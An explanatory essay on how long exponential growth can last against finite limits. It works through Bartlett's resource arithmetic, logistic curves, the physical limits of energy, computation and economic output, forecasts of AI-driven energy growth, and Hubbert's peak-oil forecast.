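# Whether exponential growth can be sustained: finite resources, exhausted opportunities and forecasts of AI progress

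## How exponential growth behaves when its resource is finite

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Money at fixed interest grows this way, and bacterial colonies, world oil production and the amount of computation companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models have all done so for periods. Such growth nearly always depends on a resource in limited supply, such as food, fuel, land or chips. Thomas Malthus asked in 1798 how long population growth could continue. Physicists and economists argued over how long growth could last during the oil crises of the 1970s, and anyone who extends recent AI trends several years ahead faces the same question. The mathematics is the same in each case and requires little more than a logarithm.

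### Growth in proportion to size

Growth is exponential whenever the amount added in each period is proportional to the amount already there. Cells divide, so twice as many cells produce twice as many new cells per hour. A firm that reinvests a fixed share of its profits, and earns the same return on every dollar, expands in the same way. If N is the size of the quantity, t is time and r is the growth rate, the rule is dN/dt = rN, where the left side stands for the amount added per unit of time. Its solution is

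N(t) = N₀·e^(rt)

with N₀ the size at the start and e about 2.718. The doubling time is the time such a quantity takes to double. Setting e^(rt) equal to 2 gives ln 2/r, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.69. The physicist Albert Bartlett, in *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, a lecture he gave for decades, taught a shortcut: divide 70 by the percentage growth per year. At 7% a year, a quantity doubles in ten years. The shortcut fails at high rates. An article on the website Resilience gives the exact formula for n% annual growth, ln 2/ln(1 + n/100), by which 70% a year means a doubling in 1.3 years and not in one.

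When a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth combined. Bartlett illustrated this with the old story of the chessboard, in which one grain of wheat goes on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The eight grains on the fourth square outnumber the seven already on the board, and the same is true of every later square. World oil production grew by about 7% a year until the 1970s, doubling about every decade, so President Carter could say that people had burned more oil in the 1950s than in all previous history, and had done so again in the 1960s.

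### The time to a ceiling

A ceiling is the highest level that a quantity can reach with a given resource or technology (ecologists say carrying capacity). Call it L. Exponential growth arrives there when N₀·e^(rT) = L, so the time remaining is

T = ln(L/N₀)/r

The time exponential growth takes to reach a ceiling depends on the logarithm of the ceiling's height, so even very high ceilings are not very far away. A ceiling a thousand times above the present level is ten doublings away, and one a million times above it is only twenty. Bartlett calculated that a world population of six billion growing at 1.3% a year would reach one person per square metre of dry land in 780 years. In 2,400 years, about three times as long, the population would be roughly a billion times larger than that and would weigh as much as the Earth.

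Bartlett's *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978) illustrates the same arithmetic with bacteria that double every minute. A bottle starts with one bacterium at 11:00 and is full at noon. It is 3% full at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. A resident of Boulder, Colorado, had written to a newspaper that the valley had no growth problem because it held fifteen times as much open land as developed land. The bottle has the same ratio of empty to filled space at 11:56, four minutes before it is full. If the bacteria find three more empty bottles, quadrupling their total space, all four bottles are full at 12:02.

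### The lifetime of a stock

The bottle limits how many bacteria can be alive at one moment. Each tonne of coal burns only once, so the coal in the ground is a stock limit, which caps the total that anyone can ever use. Text that people have already written is another stock limit. A flow limit caps the amount available per year, as with sunlight or the output of chip factories.

Suppose that a stock R remains, that present use is c per year, and that use grows at the rate r. Over the next T years total use is the integral of c·e^(rt) from 0 to T, which comes to (c/r)(e^(rT) − 1). The stock runs out when this equals R. Solving for T gives

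T = ln(1 + rR/c)/r

Bartlett derived the formula in an appendix to the 1978 paper and, in comments for the paper's twentieth anniversary, credited R. T. Robiscoe, who had published it in 1973. The ratio R/c is the number of years the stock would last at present use, the figure news stories usually quote. If a stock would last 1,000 years at present use, but use grows by 3% a year, then rR/c is 30. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 3.43, and dividing by 0.03 gives about 114 years. For a stock ten times larger, the logarithm of 301 is 5.71 and the answer is about 190 years, only 76 years longer.

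When Bartlett first applied the formula to American coal, he got 44 years and assumed his new pocket calculator was faulty, but he got the same answer with logarithm tables. The lifetimes below, in years, come from the table he published in 1998, and some differ by a year from what the formula gives.

| Yearly growth in use | Stock of 100 years at present use | Stock of 1,000 years | Stock of 10,000 years |
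|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 240 | 462 |
| 3% | 46 | 115 | 190 |
| 5% | 36 | 79 | 124 |
| 10% | 24 | 46 | 69 |

Across each row of the table, a hundredfold increase in the stock multiplies its life by between three and seven. Down each column, faster growth shortens that life considerably, at least for the larger stocks. Bartlett concluded that under exponential growth one can estimate reliably how long a resource will last without an accurate figure for its size. His extreme case was an Earth made entirely of oil, which would last 410 billion years at the 1970 rate of consumption but 342 years if consumption kept growing at the historical 7.04% a year. IIED, a research institute on environment and development, puts the life of every mineral resource base it has estimates for at millions of years or more at current rates of extraction, and suggests that society may have more pressing problems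 than depletion. But by the formula, a stock that would last a million years at current rates would last about 495 years if extraction grew by 2% a year.

Bartlett called the bottle and the oil field mathematically identical. The bottle limits a level and the field limits a running total, but the two limits are equivalent if use has grown at the rate r for a long time. All past use then adds up to c/r, so 1 + rR/c equals the original stock divided by the part already used, and the lifetime formula becomes the ceiling formula. A half-empty oil field therefore has one doubling time left, like a half-full bottle.

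### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes, as Bartlett stated openly, that use grows steadily until the last unit is gone and then drops to zero. Hardly any resource has such a history. For world oil, he assumed that 1,691 billion barrels remained, which would last 101 years at the 1970 rate of use and about 30 years at 7% growth. The oil did not run out around 2000. As Bartlett told audiences, the 7% growth stopped because OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, raised its prices. The 30-year figure was therefore a sound upper limit on how long 7% growth could last, but would have been a bad forecast of when the oil would run out, and every figure of this kind should be read the same way.

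Many economists rejected the analysis. One colleague told Bartlett that the paper was all wrong and, when Bartlett asked for a specific error, just repeated that it was all wrong. A better objection is that scarcity raises prices, and high prices make people use less, search harder and find substitutes. This is true, and it explains how growth in the use of a resource usually ends well before the resource runs out, but it does not show that the growth can continue.

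Improving efficiency is a more serious way to avoid exhaustion. If output grows at 3% a year while the resource needed per unit of output falls at 2%, use of the resource grows at only 1%, and in the table above the 1,000-year stock lasts 240 years instead of 115. If efficiency improves as fast as output grows, use stays flat, and if it improves faster, use shrinks. Use that shrinks by a constant percentage adds up to a finite total even over unlimited time, so, as Bartlett pointed out, some rate of decline always makes a stock last for ever. For a 1,000-year stock, the required decline is only 0.1% a year. But efficiency would have to keep improving by a constant percentage for just as long, and that is also an exponential trend with its own limit to look for.

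### Why finding more of the resource is not enough

If an exponentially growing quantity needs a resource in fixed proportion to its size, each doubling requires as much new resource as is already in use, and the next doubling requires twice that in the same number of years. Discoveries of the resource must therefore grow exponentially at the same rate as the quantity, and *Exploration versus Consumption* (Schreiber, 2011) makes this point. Demand grows just as fast when the resource is a stock that gets used up. At the historical growth rate of US oil consumption, for example, an amount of oil equal to all that Americans had ever used would have lasted about a decade. A friend of Bartlett's, who believed that at least that much lay undiscovered under the United States, expected it to last another 120 years because the first half had taken about 120 years to use.

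Endless outward expansion at a fixed speed can support exponential growth only for a limited time. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a speed v, through a region where resources are evenly distributed, commands a sphere of volume (4/3)πv³t³ after t years. The volume increases by a larger amount every year, but its percentage growth rate is 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. This rate does not depend on the speed. Moving ten times faster makes the sphere a thousand times larger at any given date, but its percentage growth rate at that date is the same. If the population grows at 3% a year, resources per head rise for the first century and fall ever after. This holds for expansion into space whatever limits the Sun and the galaxy set.

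Malthus's argument in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) has the same form with a slower expansion. He argued that unchecked population grows geometrically (by a constant factor), while food grows at best arithmetically (by a constant amount). If both start equal, and population doubles every 25 years while food gains one portion of its original size, their ratio after 225 years is 512 to 10. Food that grows linearly from zero has a growth rate of 1/t after time t, compared with 2/t for an area that widens at fixed speed and 3/t for a volume. The weak part of the argument was the assumption that food grows arithmetically. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet objected in 1835 that England's machines had let it trade manufactures for food, so its subsistence had risen much faster than that. But Malthus's conclusion doesn't require arithmetic growth, because a population that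 keeps doubling at a fixed interval eventually outgrows any supply whose percentage growth rate keeps falling towards zero.

### The logistic curve

Quetelet had a further complaint: Malthus had described the obstacles to population growth but had given no law for how they act. Quetelet's former pupil Pierre-François Verhulst supplied one in 1838. In modern notation it is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

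where K is the ceiling and r the growth rate in the absence of crowding. The term in brackets is a brake. When N is 1% of K, growth runs at 99% of its full rate, which is why an S-curve looks exponential early on. At half of K the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and at 90% of K it has fallen by nine tenths. The result is an S-curve, a curve that starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling; "sigmoid" names the same shape. Its inflection point, the moment when the absolute gain per year is largest, comes at exactly half the ceiling.

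Verhulst chose his growth equation for its simplicity and did not claim it was the true law. Delmas (2004), in *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population*, recounts that he wrote growth as mp − φ(p), where p is the population, m is its unhindered growth rate and φ is an unknown function that slows growth. He required only that the population have a maximum, which it approaches but never reaches in finite time. He tried making φ proportional to p², p³, p⁴ and log p, found that all four gave similar results on his data, and kept p² because it was the simplest. With φ(p) = np², the maximum is m/n. Brilhante, Gomes and Pestana, in *Modeling Risk of Extreme Events in Generalized Verhulst Models*, quote the remark that of the many S-shaped models, only Verhulst's is widely used, but its popularity is not evidence that real growth slows in exactly this way.

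K can also change over time. Using a population of 30 million in 1817, Delmas calculates that Verhulst's figures imply a ceiling of 38.6 million people for France. The population stayed around 40 million for the first half of the twentieth century, then grew past 60 million. Verhulst had allowed for this by defining the maximum relative to a country's present level of civilisation. Anyone who fits a ceiling to data is likewise estimating it for the conditions of the time, whether or not they say so.

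### Plateau, collapse or a new resource

In the logistic equation, a small population always grows and then levels off smoothly. This fits a flow limit, where the resource arrives at a fixed rate, as sunlight does for a forest, and can support a plateau indefinitely. Under a stock limit, the total amount is fixed, so any constant level of use eventually exhausts it, and use has to fall, gradually or suddenly.

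A growing population can also overshoot its limit. Quetelet thought that a population would either stop at the limit through foresight or, if it crossed the limit, come back through higher mortality. He considered a violent collision unlikely, because the obstacles multiply as the limit approaches. In the logistic equation, a population growing towards K never overshoots, because its growth slows in immediate response to the current population, N. In practice the response is delayed. Children born in good years need food later, and factories ordered in a boom open after it. If the slowdown in the equation depends instead on the population some years earlier, the population overshoots K once the delay exceeds about half a doubling time. It may then settle back, but it collapses if the excess has damaged the resource or if the population had been depleting a stock all along. Faster growth makes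 overshoot more likely, since the same delay in years covers more doublings.

In the remaining case, a new resource takes over before the old one limits growth. American coal production grew by 6.69% a year from 1860 to 1910 and then stayed roughly level for sixty years. Bartlett calculated that if the growth had continued, the country's coal would have run out by about 1967 on the low estimate of its size and by about 1990 on the high one. Instead, oil and natural gas met the growing demand for energy. The essay *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* generalises the pattern, describing long-run growth as a stack of S-curves that looks exponential while it continues and ends when there are no more curves to add. Its claim that exponentials are "always the wrong model" for growth goes too far, because an exponential is a good model for the next two doublings of something twenty doublings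 below its ceiling. The essay's practical advice is sounder. It recommends that a model of growth include the inputs that cause it and the rate at which they run down.

### Hyperbolic growth

Some quantities grow faster than exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to size, as it might if a larger population had more inventors and their inventions let the population grow faster. The equation is dN/dt = aN², where a is a constant, and its solution is N(t) = N₀/(1 − aN₀t), where N₀ is the starting size. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

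Hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, reaches a limit sooner than exponential growth does. Suppose two quantities both take 20 years to double the first time, and both have a ceiling about a thousand times their starting level. The exponential one needs ten doublings to reach it, which take 200 years. The hyperbolic one doubles in 20 years, then 10, then 5, and reaches the ceiling just before year 40. Raising the ceiling to a millionfold would give the exponential quantity another 200 years, but the hyperbolic one only about two more weeks. At year 40 the hyperbolic formula gives infinity, which no physical quantity can reach, so one can calculate a date by which the trend must break without knowing anything about the resource.

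## Calculating the outermost limit from physics

The formula for the time to a ceiling, T = ln(L/N₀)/r, requires a value for the ceiling L, and estimates of ceilings have often been wrong. France's population is now more than 50% above the ceiling implied by Verhulst's figures. Physics sets ceilings that no known technology could raise, such as the output of the Sun or the number of atoms within reach at the speed of light. These are vastly higher than present levels, but growth at ordinary rates would reach them within centuries or a few thousand years.

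### Energy

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy calculated when growth in the world's energy use would reach physical limits. People use energy at a rate of 18 terawatts (trillion watts), and for the past century this has typically grown by 2–3% a year. Murphy chose a rate of 2.3% because it multiplies energy use by ten every century, which makes the dates easy to work out. At that rate, use would reach about 100 terawatts in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. The sunlight that falls on the Earth carries about 173,000 terawatts, nearly 10,000 times present use, so four centuries of tenfold growth would bring energy use to about that level (Murphy gives "just over 400 years"). Energy use would pass the Sun's total output in about 1,300 years, and 1,100 years after that it would equal the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. The last step is impossible because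 light takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so the energy could not be collected in time.

Nuclear fusion on Earth would not depend on sunlight, but it would run into a limit on waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use on Earth ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth warms until the outflow matches the inflow. Murphy writes this balance as

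F(1 − α)·πR² + P₀·e^(rt) = 4πR²·σT⁴

The left side adds the sunlight that the Earth absorbs to the heat from human energy use. F is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), α the share that the Earth reflects (0.293), R the Earth's radius and P₀ human energy use at the start. On the right, σ is a physical constant and T the temperature in kelvins. Solving for T, and adding 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect, gives

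T = [(F(1 − α) + p₀·e^(rt))/4σ]^(1/4) + 33

where p₀ is P₀ divided by the area of the Earth's disc, about 0.1 watts per square metre in 2000. Absorbed sunlight is about 960 on the same scale. At 2.3% growth, waste heat catches up with sunlight after roughly 400 years. For the surface to reach 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water, waste heat must rise to about 2,070 watts per square metre, and it does so after about 430 years. The planet would become unlivable earlier, but not very much earlier. By the same equation, the first ten degrees of warming take about 315 years.

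Solar power on Earth adds little new heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. But growth in solar power reaches the sunlight limit at about the same date. Moving industry into space would avoid both limits, and the next limit would be the Sun's output.

Murphy claims only that growth in energy use must end in a time that is short compared with the life of a civilisation. He does not offer these calculations as a forecast. He notes that growth in energy use has been weakening for fifty years, that fossil fuels made most of it possible, and that fossil fuel use will probably stop growing within decades. Waste heat is now only about a tenth of the heat imbalance behind climate change.

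### Computation

Computing also has a physical limit that follows from very few assumptions. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated it for an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change from one state to a distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A logical operation is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise this limit, because each processor has less energy and runs proportionally slower. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The laptop's maximum entropy similarly limits its memory to about 10^31 bits.

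Computers of the time performed about 10^10 operations per second, some forty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the limit. Lloyd interpreted Moore's law broadly as a doubling of computing speed and memory every two years. Forty orders of magnitude are 133 doublings, which he estimated would take about 250 years, though he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

The ultimate laptop would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. It would need a power throughput of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits, just to remove its errors. Lloyd also considered a less extreme machine, in which each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter stores one bit. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second, a speed computers would reach in about 200 years if Moore's law continued. That is eleven orders of magnitude slower than the ultimate laptop, but computers would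 reach it only about 70 years sooner.

A civilisation can use more than one kilogram of matter. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated the most information that any civilisation could process in the future of the universe. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so very distant matter recedes faster than light and can never be reached. Krauss and Starkman imagined machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for the return trip, and the expansion reduces the energy of the returning radiation to an eighth on average. One sixty-fourth of the energy inside the horizon therefore arrives, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, and keeping anything colder than that takes a constant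 supply of energy. Dividing the collected energy by the minimum energy needed to process one bit at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

From this they concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. They did not show the last step, but going from a single bit to 1.35 × 10^120 takes 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each. A civilisation that already has computers has less time left. Magnus Vinding, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), reports that Krauss later put the limit for ours at under 400 years. Using all the matter it could ever reach, rather than a single kilogram, would therefore let a civilisation continue the trend for a few more centuries at most.

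### Economic output

In *Limits to growth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) applied the same reasoning to the world economy, which he took to double about every fifteen years. By his figures, which Vinding quotes, ten thousand years of such growth would multiply the economy by 10^200, while the galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms. With ten billion people alive today, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at the present standard of living.

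Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), used a more cautious 2% a year, roughly the growth rate of the richest countries, which means a doubling every 35 years. After 8,200 years the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. He estimated that the galaxy has 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, using the highest estimate he found for the Milky Way's mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, to avoid undercounting. Each atom would therefore have to support more than one economy the size of today's world economy. Nobody could reach more than a small part of the galaxy in that time.

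The table compares these limits by the number of doublings that each allows.

| Limit | Calculated by | Doublings | Time at the assumed growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | Murphy | 13 | about 400 years |
| The Sun's whole output | Murphy | 44 | about 1,300 years |
| Computing speed of one kilogram of matter | Lloyd | 133 | about 250 years |
| One present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy | Karnofsky | 233 | about 8,200 years |
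| All information a civilisation can ever process | Krauss and Starkman | 399 | about 600 years |

The number of doublings is fixed, so the time needed to reach the limits depends on how long each doubling takes. Karnofsky calculated that an economy that doubled every year would reach these limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. Hanson has argued from the history of growth that a faster growth mode may begin within about seventy years, with the economy doubling every seven to sixteen days. At fifteen days per doubling, the 233 doublings in the table would take less than ten years.

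### Value without more matter

Energy and computation are physical quantities, but economic output is a sum of prices, and it is not obvious that atoms limit it. Hanson's post was a reply to this objection, which the economist Bryan Caplan had raised on the blog Econlib (2009). Caplan wrote that "economics is about value, not matter" and asked why growth of 1% or 10% a year couldn't continue for ever inside simulations once people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones.

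Hanson answered that virtual experiences might be enjoyable but were unlikely to be worth such astronomical amounts. Several of Caplan's readers pointed out that simulations run on physical computers, so physics limits how many a given amount of matter and energy can support. The limits from Lloyd and from Krauss and Starkman quantify this constraint. But they apply to the amount of computing, so Caplan's growth could continue if each computation became more and more valuable.

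Whether value per unit of matter has a maximum is harder to say. Many physicists suspect that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If each state has a finite value, then the value of that region has a maximum. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out three gaps in this argument in a 2009 comment on Hanson's post. First, the finite number of states is a conjecture. Second, even if it holds, nobody knows how high the maximum is or how quickly it rises with the volume of space. Third, some arrangements of matter might have infinite value. The second point most weakens the arguments based on counting atoms, because although a maximum probably exists, nothing in physics sets it at one present-day economy per atom or at any other particular number.

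Vinding considered a related idea, that value might depend on the number of ways to arrange matter. That number can be enormous, since even a Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. He replied that people pay for a particular arrangement, such as the file that holds a film, and not for the number of possible arrangements. The atoms of the galaxy can already form as many arrangements as they will be able to in ten thousand years.

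In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky conceded that value could in principle grow faster than the supply of matter and considered what that would require. The world produces a little under 10^14 dollars' worth of goods and services a year. One way to reach an economy 10^71 times larger is for a single person to have an experience worth 10^85 dollars. Someone who valued it that highly and did not mind risk would accept near-certain immediate death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, probably none would win.

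He then tried a more generous case, in which the best second of someone's life was worth as much as the world's output for a year, a "perfect year" consisted entirely of such seconds, and every atom in the galaxy was a person having a perfect year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass even that total in 9,150 years. Karnofsky's figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high, but correcting it brings the date forward by only about 116 years. If growth continued at 2% for another 1,200 years after that, the economy would have to become another 20 billion times more valuable.

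The gamble is less convincing than it looks, because it assumes indifference to risk, which Karnofsky himself calls "iffy". Economists often assume instead that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's well-being. Growth in income by a factor of 10^71 is about 236 doublings, and on that assumption it need not make life unimaginably good. A person might therefore have no reason to risk death for a tiny chance of it.

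Karnofsky does not claim to have proved that such growth is impossible. His better argument is that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects it to last another ten thousand years, since growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of hundred years old. A civilisation that learned how to get the most value out of matter would probably approach the maximum quickly, rather than growing at a steady 2% a year for millennia.

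The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, thinks the dispute is beside the point. Replying to an earlier blog post by Murphy, he accepted that exponential growth cannot continue for ever, but denied that economists assume it does. A "long-term" trend in their models is one that lasts longer than a business cycle, so more than a decade or two. Smith expects growth to end for a reason unrelated to physics. He thinks people will eventually be satisfied, probably by altering their own desires, and will then have no reason to produce more. Of the people in this debate, only Caplan suggested that growth might go on for ever.

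### Whether physical goods can become almost free

Murphy has a separate argument, based on prices, against growth without more resources. The energy used per dollar of world output falls by about 1% a year, so output grows by about 3% a year while energy use grows by about 2%. Better efficiency accounts for some of the fall, but electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Any further growth would have to come from activities that need few resources, such as counselling, the art trade or online services.

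Murphy supposes that physical production stops growing when it makes up half of the economy, while total output keeps growing by 2.3% a year. After a century total output is ten times larger, and physical goods make up 5% of it. After two centuries all food, energy and materials together cost people only 0.5% of their income. He finds it ludicrous that goods everyone needs, and whose supply cannot grow, would become almost free, because one person could buy them all and then raise the price. He concludes that their share of the economy must stop falling at some point, and that the whole economy then stops growing. If the share cannot fall below a quarter, for example, total output can at most double after physical production stops growing, and would do so in about thirty years.

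Noah Smith answered an earlier version of this argument with the example of air. Air is finite and everyone needs it, yet it costs nothing and nobody tries to buy it all up. Anyone who tried would drive up the price and be unlikely to resell at a profit. The example refutes Murphy's monopolist scenario but not his whole argument, which is about goods in short supply. Air is free because there is more of it than people want.

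The weaker step in Murphy's argument is the inference that growth must end because physical goods keep a minimum share of spending. Such a minimum slows growth but does not stop it. Suppose that people always spend a quarter of their income on physical goods. If the supply of these goods is fixed and incomes rise, their prices rise as fast as incomes. Production of everything else can keep growing, and statisticians who correct for the change in prices will record total growth at three quarters of the rate of the non-physical sector.

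For growth to die out, physical goods would have to take up a share of spending that rises towards the whole. Suppose the supply of virtual goods grows tenfold while that of physical goods stays the same. Physical goods will become more expensive relative to virtual ones. If their relative price rises more than tenfold, people spend a larger share of their income on them, so growth in virtual goods adds less and less to total growth, which dies out. If it rises less than tenfold, the share spent on physical goods shrinks towards zero, which Murphy thought impossible. The outcome depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, and growth dies out if this stays below one. Murphy may be right that people will accept only so many virtual goods in place of food, space and real flowers, but he assumes this rather than showing it, and nobody can measure the elasticity for goods that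 do not yet exist. Even a high elasticity would not make growth endless, since virtual goods also need some energy, and the value obtained from each joule would have to rise forever.

### Faster growth from artificial intelligence

At 2–3% a year, these limits are centuries away. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, considered what would happen if artificial intelligence raised the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. They wrote the ceiling formula as t = k/r, where k is the logarithm. For the boiling point of water, k is about 10, which gives 1,000 years at 1% growth, 333 years at 3% and 67 years at 15%. For the Sun's whole output, k is about 30, which gives some 200 years at 15%. The heavy hydrogen in the oceans, the main fuel for fusion, would last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. At 15% growth, the depletion formula gives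 about 147 years, long after the Earth would have boiled.

The 67-year figure depends on a questionable starting point. Nachtrieb and Smith began with 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), their figure for world energy production, and assumed that all of it grows by 15% a year. But 15% is their figure for the recent growth of AI's power demand alone, and AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is an even smaller share of its energy. Growing from there to 633 exajoules at 15% a year would take at least 28 years, so the boiling point would be at least 95 years away. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, called the 67 years an upper bound because the Earth becomes uninhabitable long before it boils. That is true if all energy use grows by 15% a year, but if only AI's does, its low starting level adds more years than the earlier end point removes.

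Nachtrieb and Smith did not establish that 15% growth will continue. They also simulated energy supply and demand, but used constant growth rates as inputs. They note that several factors, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of training data, may slow AI before it reaches any physical limit. The inverse relation between growth rate and time in their result does not depend on the forecast. If the growth rate is five times higher, any fixed limit is reached five times sooner.

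Better technology may raise the practical limits at the same time. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that an AI far more capable than people would probably loosen the limits on growth at first, but that much faster growth could soon use up the gain. The arithmetic supports this. If a new technology multiplies the available resources by a thousand, it allows ten more doublings, which take about 350 years at 2% growth but ten months in an economy that doubles every month.

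### Why physical limits do not date a slowdown

A physical limit is enough to refute the claim that a trend can continue for ever, but like Bartlett's 30 years for oil, it is only an upper bound, because something else usually stops the trend first. For example, in 2004, four years after Lloyd's paper and some 250 years before his limit, Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz processor because it would have been too hard to cool. An industry roadmap had expected a later generation of chips to run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 to 4 (Markov 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). Manufacturers began putting several slower processors on one chip instead.

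Markov distinguishes tight limits, which real devices come close to, from loose ones, which lie far beyond anything in use. One loose limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Chips use so much more energy than this that the limit does not affect their design, whereas heat, wiring and design costs do.

He also describes an apparently fundamental limit that engineers got round. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the laws of optics prevent a lens from focusing 193-nanometre light to a spot smaller than about 69 nanometres. Yet manufacturers used this light for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations of chips, by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. The law still limited the size of the spot, but manufacturers could print finer features without a smaller spot. Before relying on a physical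 limit, one should check that it applies to the quantity that is growing, and not just to one method of producing it.

The limits also do not determine what path growth will take. Karnofsky thinks that growth may slow gradually, speed up until it meets the limits, or end in a catastrophe, and none of these conflicts with physics. Vinding argues that the growth rate of the world economy has already peaked. By the estimates he uses, it was 5.9% in 1965 and 3.5% in 2012, although the economy doubled three times in between. Earlier in history, growth had always been faster after three doublings, apart from rare fluctuations. If the decline after 1965 mirrored the earlier rise, growth would fall to 1.8% by 2037 and 1% by 2082.

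Vinding has doubts about this model. The three doublings before 1965 took 65 years and the three after it only 47, so growth was not symmetric around that year. He concludes only that it would be overconfident to give more than a 90% probability to faster growth in the future. A few decades of falling growth rates can't support a much stronger claim. Hanson instead expects growth to speed up until the economy doubles every week or two. Every limit in the table allows both a gradual decline in growth rates from 1965 and explosive growth later this century, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

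## Finding out whether a new resource can replace the old one

Most of the limits that stop growth in practice apply to only one resource or technology. Processor speeds stalled because chips overheated, far below any fundamental physical limit. When American coal production levelled off, energy use kept growing, because oil and gas replaced coal. To judge how long a trend can last, forecasters therefore have to find out what the growth consumes and whether something else could take its place. Some who tried this overlooked a replacement, and others counted on one that never came.

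### American oil

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, M. King Hubbert (1956), a geologist at Shell, forecast that US oil production would peak within about fifteen years. Production had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and Hubbert argued that no finite resource could support such growth for long. Production of a finite resource must start and end at zero, and the area under the curve of yearly production equals the total amount ever produced. Hubbert estimated that total for US oil at 150 billion barrels, of which companies had already extracted a little over 50 billion. Because production was still rising and old fields decline slowly, almost any curve with the right area had to peak around 1965. Adding 50 billion barrels to the estimate, as much as eight fields the size of the East Texas oil field, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

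US oil production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, and fell to 1.8 billion by 2008. The geophysicist David Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, recounts that the US National Academy of Sciences called Hubbert's theory a "mathematical proof". But the forecast was less exact than that suggests. The date came from the higher of Hubbert's two estimates, and the Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* gives the peak in that estimate as 3 billion barrels a year, about a seventh below the actual figure.

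Companies then learned to extract oil from shale and other dense rock by drilling sideways through a layer and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. US production passed its 1970 peak in 2018. In 2019 it reached 4.5 billion barrels, more than 13 times what Hubbert's main curve gave for that year. Oil from these dense rocks, called "tight" oil, made up about 64% of US production in 2023, according to *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States*, from the Energy Information Administration (EIA).

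Hubbert's total covered only oil that companies could produce "by methods now in use", although he described how a new method had revived production in Illinois. Oil production there rose after 1905, when geologists searched for oil by studying surface rocks, and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 prospectors began using the seismograph, which detects structures underground, and production soon reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew a single peak for the country. He thought better recovery techniques would come too slowly to shift the peak and would only make the decline more gradual.

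Deming, who is openly hostile to Hubbert, concludes that the theory was flawed from the start because Hubbert admitted that production could have several peaks. This is too harsh if the forecast is read as applying only to the methods of 1956, because on those terms it held up for decades. But the criticism is right that reserves can increase. A reserve figure is an estimate of what people can extract profitably with current methods, so it can grow even while extraction continues. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank, gives iron ore as an example. The world had reserves of 19 billion tonnes in 1950, mined 37.6 billion tonnes over the next fifty years, and had reserves of 140 billion tonnes in 2000.

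Hubbert considered what would replace oil. He listed the shales of Colorado, which release oil when heated, but he looked mainly to nuclear power, since a gram of uranium-235 gives as much heat as three tons of coal. He assumed that breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they consume, would become standard fairly soon. They never did, and his inventory did not include the replacement that eventually arrived.

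His critics were more accurate about the amount of oil. Richard Gonzalez predicted in 1957 that new techniques and discoveries would show the estimate of 150 to 200 billion barrels to be too low, and companies had produced 239 billion by 2021. But a good estimate of the total would not have helped anyone foresee the 38-year decline. The US Geological Survey estimated 650 billion barrels in 1963, according to Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*, and production still began to fall seven years later.

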